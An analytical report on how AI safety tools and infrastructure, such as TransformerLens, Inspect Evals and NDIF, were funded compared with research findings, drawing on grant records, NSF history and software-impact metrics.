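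Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, was one of the fund's backers. It also helped launch the Alignment Project, AISI's largest programme of outside grants, and ran its own call for AI safety research. Coefficient Giving recommended that call to people who wanted to estimate how often a model would misbehave in very rare situations, so both funders were interested in at least one of the same research questions.

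Schmidt Sciences' research grants could also lead to free computing. By 2025 the Center for AI Safety was accepting new outside users of its cluster only if they had won a Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety research. New applicants who maintained software libraries and wanted to test them on large models therefore also needed a grant for a study.

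## How much went to infrastructure, and how did funders judge the results?

NSF, AISI, Coefficient Giving and Manifund don't publish how much of their safety money went to tools and how much to findings. But Manifund names every grant its regrantors make, so anyone can count how many went to each. It lists 146 grants for its 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026 and paid out about $2.0 million.

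### Counting one fund's grants

A workable rule is to count a grant as infrastructure if its main purpose is to build or maintain software, hosted models, computing services, datasets or tests, and researchers outside the team already use them. The rule requires existing outside use because a grant's listed title doesn't show whether anyone will reuse something new.

Four projects clearly pass. Inspect Evals received $50,000, the software engineer working on Inspect $20,000, TransformerLens about $18,000, and SAELens with its related projects about $7,000. These nine grants, out of 146, total about $95,000, or just under 5% of the $2.0 million.

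A looser rule would include newer tools and the organisations that make them. The largest addition is $40,000 for Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds open tools for examining AI systems. Transluce also does research, and the list does not show which activity the money funded. Another $3,000 went to tools and test models for studying whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. These additions bring the total to $138,000, or about 7%.

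Some grants are hard to classify. The list gives no description of Luthien's $20,000 grant. It describes the $15,000 for Coordinal Research as accelerating research on deploying AI safely, which could mean shared tools or the group's own studies. Counting both as infrastructure brings the total to $173,000, nearly 9%. Including two new tests of AI models, Agent Island and LLMMatrix, would add only about $8,000.

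| What the count includes | Amount added | Running total | Share of $2.0 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that outside researchers already used | $95,000 | $95,000 | 5% |
| Transluce and the tools for studying written reasoning | $43,000 | $138,000 | 7% |
| Luthien, Coordinal Research and the two new tests | $43,000 | $181,000 | 9% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | $316,000 | 16% |

Lightcone Infrastructure does not qualify as infrastructure under the rule. It runs the discussion site LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and a conference venue called Lighthaven. Researchers use all three to talk to each other, not to run experiments. Including Lightcone because of its name could substantially distort the count.

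Part of the other 95% went to research. Forethought, which studies how the world might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000, and a new research group in Sydney received $150,000 in bridge funding. Regrantors also paid for travel, a blogging fellowship, videos and a musical. They gave $100,000 to a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI, slightly more than they gave to all four established tools combined.

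Four people gave the $95,000: Neel Nanda ($40,000), Marius Hobbhahn ($30,000), Ryan Kidd ($23,000) and Austin Chen ($2,000). Without Nanda and Hobbhahn, infrastructure's share would have been just over 1%. All nine grants date from July to October 2025, and no grant in the remaining eight months of the cycle clearly meets the rule.

### Why one fund cannot stand for the field

Manifund's $2.0 million is less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety and related work in 2025. The fund is also unusual by design, because Manifund told its regrantors that larger funders probably knew about any organisation that had already raised $1 million, and that its donors were not excited about replacing money those funders would have given. Regrantors therefore have reason to avoid tools that a large funder pays for, and the count omits any tool they avoid.

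It is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the figure, because a preference for early-stage projects disadvantages old libraries but a willingness to fill gaps between larger grants helps them.

Any percentage for the whole field would also depend heavily on a few large awards. NSF's award for NDIF averages $2.25 million a year, more than Manifund's entire cycle. Adding one such year to Manifund's grants would raise the share for infrastructure from 5% to 55%. Adding Resolution's $160 million, which is mostly for research, would then cut it to less than 2%. So the 5% fairly describes how one group of experts spent money they could use as they liked, but it is a poor guide to the field as a whole.

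### $9 million and $18,000

The funding gap between individual tools is easier to measure. NSF announced $9 million over four years for NDIF. Public records since 2023 list about $18,000 for TransformerLens by name, all of it the bridge money from 2025. NDIF's award is about 500 times as large.

The true total for TransformerLens is higher, because Bryce Meyer had further funding in 2025 from a source he did not name. But the missing money is unlikely to close the gap with the NDIF award. Anthony Duong said $15,000 a month would replace his industry salary. Paying one maintainer that much for the four years from 2023 to 2026 would come to $720,000, or 8% of that award.

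Much of the difference reflects what the two projects do. NDIF has to run very large models and train researchers. It also has a bigger team, and lists three engineers and an outreach manager in addition to the five academics who lead it. The ratio therefore doesn't show that NSF paid too much or that the regrantors paid too little. To judge that, a funder would need to know what each tool added to research, which funders have measured in very different ways.

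### Valuing a grant by the money that followed

Manifund's regrantors gave the research group Timaeus $143,000 in 2023. In a 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund valued that funding at $7.6 million because some of the group's members had since helped found Resolution.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) gives the calculation, which treats the grant like an early investment in a startup:

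1. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all its funders in 2023.
2. Resolution received $160 million in 2026. About half its founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund cautiously credited Timaeus with 20%, or $32 million.
3. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives a 53-fold return.
4. Multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives about $7.6 million.

Manifund said it treated each year's donations as a single funding round and assumed that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year. Under these assumptions, one grant had more than repaid the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors had given away since the programme began.

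That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit for Resolution, the stake is worth less than $5.2 million. The calculation also uses the full $160 million, part of which is conditional. With only the $108 million base, the return falls to 36-fold and the stake to about $5.15 million, so the grant roughly breaks even.

Jesse Richardson, who works at Manifund, thought that Timaeus would probably have raised its later funding without Manifund's regrants, but that the regrants got it started several months sooner and made its finances more secure. If he is right, Manifund's donors can take credit for those months but not for a fixed share of everything that followed.

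### Why this measure favours growth

Unlike a startup investment, a grant doesn't buy a share of the recipient, and its size depends mainly on what the recipient plans to spend. The price of a share in a startup reflects what the company is expected to earn.

The size of a grant indicates only the minimum that the funder thought the work was worth. Coefficient Giving presumably thought Resolution's work would be worth at least $160 million, and it had strong reasons to check. But suppose it gave a library $60,000 because that was all the maintainer needed. Its staff might privately believe the library was worth $5 million, and Manifund's calculation would not include that estimate.

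A library that raises $60,000 in its first year and still needs $60,000 in its fourth has a return of 1, whether ten researchers use it or a thousand. If the maintainer then halves the cost, perhaps by having an AI model draft routine code, the return drops to 0.5, and the early donor appears to have lost half the money.

Favouring early grants also puts maintenance at a disadvantage. Manifund argues that the first donation to a successful organisation can be worth orders of magnitude more than a later one. This makes sense for a team that might otherwise never start, but for a library with hundreds of users, the most valuable grant may be one made in its fifth year, just before its only maintainer has to leave.

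In the same appeal, Manifund praised Neuronpedia for becoming infrastructure that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy for becoming the standard test in its subfield. It did not apply the calculation to tools. It listed Neuronpedia's later donors but did not estimate a return on its $2,500. For Apollo Research, it estimated a return of about ten times, based on the company's later fundraising.

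Use is a better measure for a tool, although citing Google DeepMind and Anthropic as users introduces its own bias. Both can afford to build what they need, so Neuronpedia may matter more to a student who cannot. A tool that only students use could do as much good but look far less impressive in an appeal to donors.

Richardson's earlier review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, judged Timaeus by a different standard. He wrote that success had meant finding out whether the team's research programme was worth pursuing, and he thought the papers that followed showed that it was. That is the usual test for a finding, and it doesn't depend on how large the organisation became.

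Richardson also looked at a grant that resembles maintenance, in which two regrantors gave $9,000 towards updating Gavin Leech's popular 2023 guide to AI safety research. The 2024 version was about as thorough but drew roughly half as many upvotes on LessWrong. Richardson called this somewhat worse than he had hoped, but he still endorsed the grant because an update can be less eye-catching and still necessary. Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less sure that it had been a particularly good grant. The upvote count doesn't resolve this disagreement, since readers rarely get excited about an update.

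### What government funders count

Government agencies mostly count people and projects. NSF reports how many research teams and students NAIRR, the national pool of computing resources, has supported. NSF also says that much of their work would have been difficult or impossible without NAIRR, but it has not quantified this claim, which is the one that would show whether NAIRR changed research. AISI has similarly reported how many people contributed code to Inspect.

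NSF's *Cyberinfrastructure for Sustained Scientific Innovation (CSSI)*, a call for shared research software and services, emphasised "quantitative metrics with targets for delivery and usage". The public record of the NDIF award does not link it to this or any other call, and the award description reproduced on HigherGov contains no usage targets. In its two-year review of NAIRR in 2026, NSF still described what NDIF "will provide", although researchers had been using it for about a year.

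NDIF tracks its impact by counting the papers that used its tools. It asks authors to email when they publish such work, and its engineers have written a program that searches for papers citing or using the tools, which should catch papers whose authors forget to email. One NDIF web page lists 32 papers from leading conferences and other venues, and a more recent NDIF total is over 110. The two figures may differ because of their dates or because of which papers NDIF chose to include.

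An NSF-funded project produced a more systematic method. *Towards Developing an Open-Infrastructure for Assessing the Progress, Success, and Impacts*, by Arora and Sondhi, distinguishes progress, success and impact as three things a funder might measure. For software, progress includes finished features and fixed bugs. Success means that the software is reliable, arrives on budget and has a reasonable number of users. Impact includes new projects or breakthroughs that the software made possible.

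For NDIF, progress would be a new version of NNsight, success would be a busy, dependable service, and impact would be a discovery about a 405-billion-parameter model that the researchers could not have studied elsewhere. NSF has published counts that measure this kind of success for NAIRR, but its reasons for funding NDIF were mostly about impact.

Arora and Sondhi want to keep expert judgement in any assessment and use numbers to support it. They also point out that projects have no common way of measuring the same thing, so funders cannot easily compare them. US agencies tried to document the returns on federal research through a joint programme, STAR Metrics, but it ended in 2022.

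### What downloads and stars miss

Maintainers of free software often have little to show a funder except download counts. A download does not prove that anyone ran the software, and one person or an automated program can download it many times. The logs of PyPI, the main index of Python software, include downloads by programs that copy packages to other servers. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), a study of what makes people download software, excluded known programs of this kind and compared medians because the averages were so volatile.

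Biologists have found similar problems with Bioconductor, a large collection of biology software. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* (2023) describes faulty scripts that download the same package hundreds or thousands of times. Even packages that nobody supports any longer are still downloaded steadily.

Automated checks also inflate download counts. A project that reinstalls a library for testing 20 times a day can produce 7,300 downloads in a year without adding a new user. A package can also have many downloads because other packages need it, though its users may never have heard of it. Funders should want to know about software that much else depends on, but they cannot tell from a download count whether the downloads come from such dependence or from a broken script.

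Developers could write software that reports each use to them. Ithaka S+R's *Sustaining Open Source Software in the Research Enterprise*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, describes one community that decided against even recording installations, mainly for privacy reasons. Safety researchers may have further reasons to object, because some study unreleased models or ways to attack AI systems.

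Use is easier to measure for hosted services than for libraries. Every NDIF experiment passes through its servers, so its operators can count users and see which models they choose without adding anything to the researchers' computers. The maintainers of TransformerLens, a library, can't do this. A funder that insists on precise usage figures will therefore tend to favour services over libraries, even if the libraries do more for research.

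Stars, which people use to bookmark projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, are even weaker evidence. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identified 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts involved in suspected campaigns to inflate star counts. Genuine stars can also mislead. In April 2026, NDIF's NNsight library had 891 stars, while the software that runs NDIF's servers had 44. Researchers can use the service without looking at the server code, so the code's star count is almost useless as a measure of the service's value, even though the service is the part that needs the expensive hardware.

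### What citations miss

Citations are a closer measure of research use because a paper's author has chosen to mention the tool, but many authors don't mention the tools they use. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) describes an earlier study that traced formal citations of software. Only 22.3% of those citations were to the software itself, and about two-thirds of these, or roughly 15% of the total, identified the code. Most of the rest cited an article about the software instead.

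According to *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software*, the search engine Semantic Scholar drops 22.9% of direct references to software and attaches wrong details to about 16% of those it keeps.

NDIF asks people to cite the same paper whether they used its servers or only the NNsight library, so a citation does not show which they used.

Citations also arrive months or years after the work, which is too late for a maintainer whose funding lasts two months. *Best practices in software citation* (2026) adds that citations favour popular tools over niche ones that may have had more effect. It suggests recording whether a paper mentions, uses, builds on or extends a tool. A paper that only lists TransformerLens as related software would then count differently from one that used it for every experiment.

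Funders could collect some of this evidence themselves. Participants in a workshop described by Ithaka S+R proposed that grant recipients list in their final reports all the software they used, and that foundations publish this information. Coefficient Giving and AISI pay for many of the studies that rely on these tools, so they could learn a good deal by adding one question to a form. They would also need to ask what the researchers would have done without each tool. Some would have switched to another library within a day, while others would have spent months writing their own or dropped the study, and a list of software would not distinguish these cases.

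## Was infrastructure underfunded compared with findings?

A funder could judge whether a single infrastructure grant was the better use of money by estimating what a study would have achieved with the same amount. None of the funders behind NDIF, Inspect, EleutherAI's software or the interpretability libraries published such an estimate. The reasons they gave for their funding mostly concerned who would use a tool and how good its makers were.

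| Funder and decision | Reason for | Reason against, or reservation | Were findings mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, NDIF | Academics could not see inside leading models, and sharing saves money | None published | Yes, as research the service would make possible |
| AISI, Inspect | Common, open methods of testing, and British leadership | None published | Only as better evaluations by other people |
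| Coefficient Giving, 2025 research call | Benchmarks would show whether interpretability methods work | None given for leaving out maintenance | Yes, most of the call was for them |
| CoreWeave, chips for EleutherAI | Open-source code and competition with Microsoft | None published | No |
| Long-Term Future Fund, EleutherAI | None published | The work looked like capabilities research | Yes, the fund offered to pay for alignment research |
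| Long-Term Future Fund, websites | Useful support that outsiders rarely see | Two managers doubted the quality | No |
| Nanda, TransformerLens | Faster work for people outside large organisations | His own projects would benefit | Only as other people's work |
| Hobbhahn and Nanda, Inspect Evals | A competent team and many users | A larger funder should take over | No |
| Chen, Neuronpedia | A very well-made website | He was unsure it would help technical safety | No |

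The Long-Term Future Fund came closest to directly comparing infrastructure with findings when it told Connor Leahy that it would rather pay some of the same people to do alignment research. But it was choosing between safety and capabilities, and would presumably have turned down a capabilities paper too. Hobbhahn and Nanda thought Inspect Evals deserved more money than it had, but that doesn't show whether they thought it deserved more than the studies other funders were paying for.

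### A target for the whole of NSF

The National Science Board, which governs NSF, has openly weighed infrastructure against research, although for American science as a whole. In December 2002 it published a draft report that called infrastructure's 22% of the NSF budget "too low". According to the American Institute of Physics's *National Science Board Seeks Comment on Infrastructure Report* (2002), the board hoped that budget growth would supply most of the extra money. But it wanted to meet the more urgent needs partly by raising infrastructure's share, which would leave a smaller share for everything else.

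Life scientists liked the idea of more equipment but worried that the money would come from research grants, Agres reports in *Support for fortifying NSF*. The board gave way, and its final version, in April 2003, no longer suggested taking the money from other NSF budgets, according to Agres's *NSF tools review*.

The National Science Board recommended a range of 22% to 27%. NSF was already spending 22%, so it could follow this advice without moving any money. The board's *Study of Operations and Maintenance Costs for NSF Facilities* (2018) put the actual share at about 23.5% over the previous 15 years and recommended that the board and NSF reconsider the range. All 22 board members lost their seats in April 2026, according to Cobb (2026).

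A target share for infrastructure can mislead when the total budget changes. In its 2024 plan, NSF devoted $2.16 billion of $9.06 billion to infrastructure, or 24%. Its 2026 budget request would have raised that share to 37% while cutting infrastructure funding by a third. The share would have risen only because everything else was to be cut by almost two-thirds. In the computing directorate, which made the NDIF award, infrastructure spending would have fallen by 59%.

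Congress did not adopt that request. It gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, but a House subcommittee then proposed 20% less for 2027, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). NSF commits NDIF's money in installments, so a cut that large could affect the later ones.

AI safety funders can't apply the 22–27% range directly, because it covers research ships, telescopes and national laboratories as well as software, and needs vary greatly between subjects. In 2002, according to AIP, NSF's engineering programme spent 1% of its budget on tools, while geosciences spent 39% on infrastructure. NDIF is much like a telescope, because researchers share expensive equipment that one university could not buy. TransformerLens needs hardly any equipment, and most of its cost is labour.

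### The case that tools were underfunded

Inspect Evals and TransformerLens have many users who gain a little and few who would pay the full cost, so they depend on funders who look beyond their own needs. Organisations that do not coordinate also pay for the same work several times. Abbas and colleagues say that organisations waste computing power by independently reproducing one another's evaluation results. They suggest a shared database of trusted results that records each result's source.

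Career incentives in science make the shortage worse, because researchers get more credit for publishing a new test than for repairing an old one. Abbas and colleagues found that the original code for published tests was often buggy, as one would expect if researchers had little reason to polish it. But these incentives explain a shortage of volunteers better than a shortage of grants. A professional engineer such as Meyer or Duong mainly needs a salary, which a funder can provide without changing how universities promote people.

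Small lapses in maintenance can do a lot of harm when many people share a tool. The worst may be the ones nobody notices, such as the undetected cheating and badly configured tools that Arcadia Impact described on Manifund. These can lead researchers to publish wrong results, so saving money on maintenance can damage the findings funders wanted.

Arcadia Impact had evidence that such problems bothered people. It interviewed more than a dozen researchers and engineers in June 2025, and eight staff at AISI and its US counterpart sent it detailed feedback that September. It did not report how many hours these people had lost, which is the figure a funder would most need.

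The last argument that infrastructure was underfunded is that grants end while people still need the tool. This is an old problem. In 1957 NSF's first director, Alan Waterman, wrote that the continuing costs of large research equipment "raise more problems than original construction costs". Running an NSF facility costs about 7% of its construction cost each year, according to the National Science Board, and many facilities operate for 20 to 40 years. Running such a facility over its lifetime therefore costs 1.4 to 2.8 times as much as building it.

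NSF's spending on operations and maintenance also fell behind. It grew by only 3% after inflation between 2002 and 2017, while the agency's total budget grew by 18%. The National Science Board did not consider these costs a problem for the agency as a whole, but it found that some divisions and facility operators had put off maintenance, reduced their scientific plans or left equipment underused, and that agency leaders could not easily see these choices.

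### What happened to Neurodata Without Borders

Neuroscience has a recent software example. Neurodata Without Borders is a free standard for storing recordings of nerve cells, along with details of the experiments that produced them, so that laboratories can analyse each other's data. A group of research organisations founded it in 2014, and the Kavli Foundation paid for most of the prototype. The BRAIN Initiative, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), began supporting it shortly before its wider release in 2019.

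The project's main grant had provided more than $1 million a year since 2021 and was due to end on 28 February 2026. The team had not found a replacement, according to The Transmitter's *Neurophysiology data-sharing system faces funding cliff*. Oliver Rübel, one of the grant's two leaders, compared the software to a road without regular maintenance, which people could keep driving on for a while but nobody would repair or extend to new places.

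NWB warned on its website that losing the money would break up the team that maintained the software. A later preview of the page does not include the warning, and it contains no explanation for the change or mention of a new funder. Even without the money, some work could continue on smaller grants.

Neurodata Without Borders closely resembles AI safety infrastructure in some ways. Several of the BRAIN Initiative's own data collections use the standard, much as AISI's researchers use Inspect Evals, and one funder was paying for most of its upkeep. Its maintainers also had to keep up with new methods of collecting data, as the maintainers of TransformerLens have to keep up with new models. But Neurodata Without Borders had about five years of steady funding, at a level far above any publicly recorded for TransformerLens.

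The Neurodata Without Borders crisis is weaker evidence that funders prefer findings. Congress had cut the BRAIN Initiative's budget, including a reduction of more than half in one of its main sources in 2023, so there was less money for studies too. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) *BRAIN Initiative* notice, updated in May 2026, also offers grants specifically for bringing shared resources into everyday neuroscience. None of the AI safety programmes run by AISI or Coefficient Giving has a regular category like this, though NIH's category did not prevent the crisis.

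### A programme for essential software

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, set out to fund existing software. It argued that many projects suffer from a lack of investment a few years into development, according to BSSw's *Essential Open Source Software for Science program*. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2024) counted 193 grants over six rounds since 2019, worth $51.8 million in total, or an average of about $268,000 each. That average is almost 15 times the bridge funding that TransformerLens received in 2025.

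The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software for Science* evaluates the first five rounds. Every project asked for money for technical work, while mature projects also wanted to improve their documentation and build a community of contributors. Their maintainers usually felt able to solve technical problems themselves but wanted help managing the project, keeping it going and attracting contributors. AI safety has similar needs. When Arcadia Impact faced a shortfall, for example, it worried about losing managers as well as engineers.

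The evaluation found that scientists cited and mentioned the funded software extensively, and that nearly half of the funded proposals led to work with other open-source projects. But the initiative had chosen tools that were already widely used, so their later popularity is poor evidence of what the grants added. The evaluation called measuring the programme's effect on biomedical research "a challenging task" and relied partly on examples of discoveries and new resources connected to the software. It did not estimate what $51.8 million of research grants would have produced.

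The programme shows that a large funder can fund maintenance through regular competitions. It cost less than a sixth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety and related work in 2025 alone. AI safety tools have far fewer users than biology software, so a similar programme for them could be much smaller.

### The case that they were not

AI models change quickly, so a tool built for one generation may be of little use for the next. On Manifund, Michael Schmatz, who works on AISI's hacking and autonomy tests, praised Inspect Evals for making public tests of general ability easy to run, but he said running them was something his former team "used to do" quite a bit. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, or its questions have appeared in their training data, a funder has little reason to pay for its maintenance.

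Rapid change is a good reason to let old benchmarks go, but it makes maintaining a popular library more valuable. Version 2 of TransformerLens supported about 200 models, and its design had been falling behind. A modest amount of money helped replace it. By the time Meyer posted his later update on Manifund, the test release of the new version could in principle load almost 5,000 models.

The case for funding infrastructure is also weaker when companies give good tools away, as Anthropic did with Petri. A philanthropist who paid somebody to build the same tool would have wasted the money. But companies choose what to release, and Anthropic announced no money for Petri's upkeep. Free tools therefore reduce the need for grants to build new tools more than the need for grants to maintain existing ones.

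Findings can also change what people do straight away. Bloom, for example, switched to sparse autoencoders partly because of other researchers' advances. A government deciding how to respond to a new model also needs to know what the model can do, which it cannot learn from a testing framework alone.

The National Science Board's *Bridging the Gap* (2018) says that infrastructure often takes longer than research grants to produce returns. This delay counts heavily against a new platform if dangerous AI may be only a few years away, but much less against repairing a library that people are already using. Research that produces findings quickly also often depends on shared tools.

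Tools are wasted unless researchers have funding to use them. Astronomers faced an extreme version of this problem with the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope. AIP reported in 2018 that an NSF official named Kinney had warned that paying all the telescope's running costs would leave the astronomy division no money for individual research awards. Nobody would then have funding to do research with the telescope.

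Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) has had a milder version of this problem. Ashley Juavinett, who wrote a textbook about working with its data, told The Transmitter that early efforts had gone into converting data to the format, and that researchers were not yet using those data as much as people had hoped. NWB counts 231 publications that reused data. Its main grant has provided more than $5 million since 2021, which works out to at least $22,000 per publication, not counting the authors' own costs. This estimate is crude, because some of the papers may be older than the grant and the software has other uses, but a funder could compare this kind of estimate with the cost of a new study.

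AI safety's established tools have less of this problem because they already have many users. Neuronpedia's early explanation game showed that the danger is greater for a new tool whose users are still hypothetical.

Research money is also scarce, so grants for tools leave less for research. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19%, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some of the rest were weak, but the fund had also put on hold many applications that met its standard. If it had spent more on maintenance, it would have had to turn down more of those.

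Some people now think good projects are scarcer than money. EA Funds is betting that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that AI safety does not have enough organisations to use it. Duong's experience suggests that money is the scarcer of the two for tools, since he had a record of useful work on Inspect and still went unpaid for five months.

### Do AI coding assistants change the answer?

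AI models can now write working software from a description, so a team may be able to build a tool when it needs one instead of depending on a shared library. This may be the most important argument against funding tools in advance. A grant to spend six months building a general analysis tool looks much less attractive if a researcher can get a small one in an afternoon.

The argument is weaker when people need the same tool. Suppose 30 teams each ask an AI model to write software for the same test. They may end up with 30 slightly different scoring methods, and EleutherAI found that such differences can greatly change scores on MMLU. Each team also has to check its own version, whereas a shared version needs only one careful check and lets everyone compare results.

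A mistake in shared infrastructure spreads further. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection could become a single point of failure, or a "monoculture" that misses important abilities. A few independent versions of an important test would reduce that risk, and AI assistants make those versions cheaper too.

Maintainers can also use AI assistants, as Larson planned to do for TransformerLens, but contributors who use them can submit more changes for review. Unless AI models can also do the reviewing, maintainers could end up with more work than before. AI assistants give funders less reason to pay for first versions of simple tools, but funders may still need to pay someone to decide which code is correct.

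### How many hours must a maintainer save?

A simple sum makes the choice clearer. Suppose a funder has $90,000 and can pay either a maintainer for a year or a team doing a study. At the rates that regrantors paid in 2025, a year of Meyer's time would have cost $60,000 and a year of Duong's $120,000, so $90,000 is a reasonable middle figure. The sum also needs some assumptions:

- An hour of research costs $80. Inspect Evals' budget of £90,000 for about three full-time staff over three months comes to roughly that, at 40 hours a week.
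- The research grant pays only for people's time, with nothing for computing.
- Users spend every hour they save on more research.
- An hour that the maintainer saves is worth as much as an hour that the research grant buys.
- Only savings within the year count.

The research grant then buys 90,000 ÷ 80 = 1,125 hours of work. To match it, the maintainer has to save users 1,125 hours in total, or about 28 weeks of one person's time.

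More generally, let N be the number of users and h the hours that each one saves. Let G be the size of the grant and w the cost of an hour. Finally, let r be the value of an hour on the funded study divided by the value of an hour of the users' work. The maintainer breaks even when:

N × h = r × G ÷ w

| Active users | Hours each must save if r = 1 | Hours each must save if r = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 113 | 563 |
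| 50 | 23 | 113 |
| 500 | 2.3 | 11 |

If each of the 500 code projects that rely on TransformerLens had one active user, a maintainer would only have to save each user a little over two hours a year. Many of those projects are probably finished or abandoned. If there were only 50 active users, the maintainer would have to save each of them about three working days a year. That still seems achievable, because a researcher could easily lose three days adding a new type of model without help.

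The hours saved must be ones that users would otherwise have lost. If volunteers would have fixed half the problems anyway, the maintainer has to solve twice as many to break even. AI assistants that let users patch a library themselves would have a similar effect.

But the answer depends mostly on r. The cost of an hour might be wrong by a factor of two, and funders can find out roughly how many people use a tool. They may disagree far more about whether one study is worth five or ten times as much as the ordinary work of the tool's users. A funder who expects a few brilliant projects to matter more than all the rest will choose a high r for a study that looks brilliant. With ten users and an r of 5, each user would have to save 563 hours, more than a quarter of a working year.

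Funders often have a good reason to set r close to 1. Coefficient Giving and AISI pay for many studies that use shared tools, so it would be odd for them to value their own grantees' time at a fifth of the next applicant's. With r near 1, a year of maintenance for a library with 50 or more active users is probably worth more than a typical new study. The 2025 regrants suggest that funders were missing such opportunities, since TransformerLens and Inspect Evals had enough users but their maintainers were still looking for a few months' pay. The case is much weaker for a new tool with ten likely users, and a second maintainer would usually save fewer hours than the first.

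Hosted models are harder to judge this way. At $80 an hour, NDIF's $9 million would buy 112,500 hours of research, or about 94 hours for each of the 1,200 members of its online community. Not all the members run experiments on its servers, and the $9 million excludes the cost of the supercomputers. NDIF also makes studies possible for researchers who could not otherwise load a 405-billion-parameter model. NSF would have to judge the value of those studies separately, because hours saved don't measure it.
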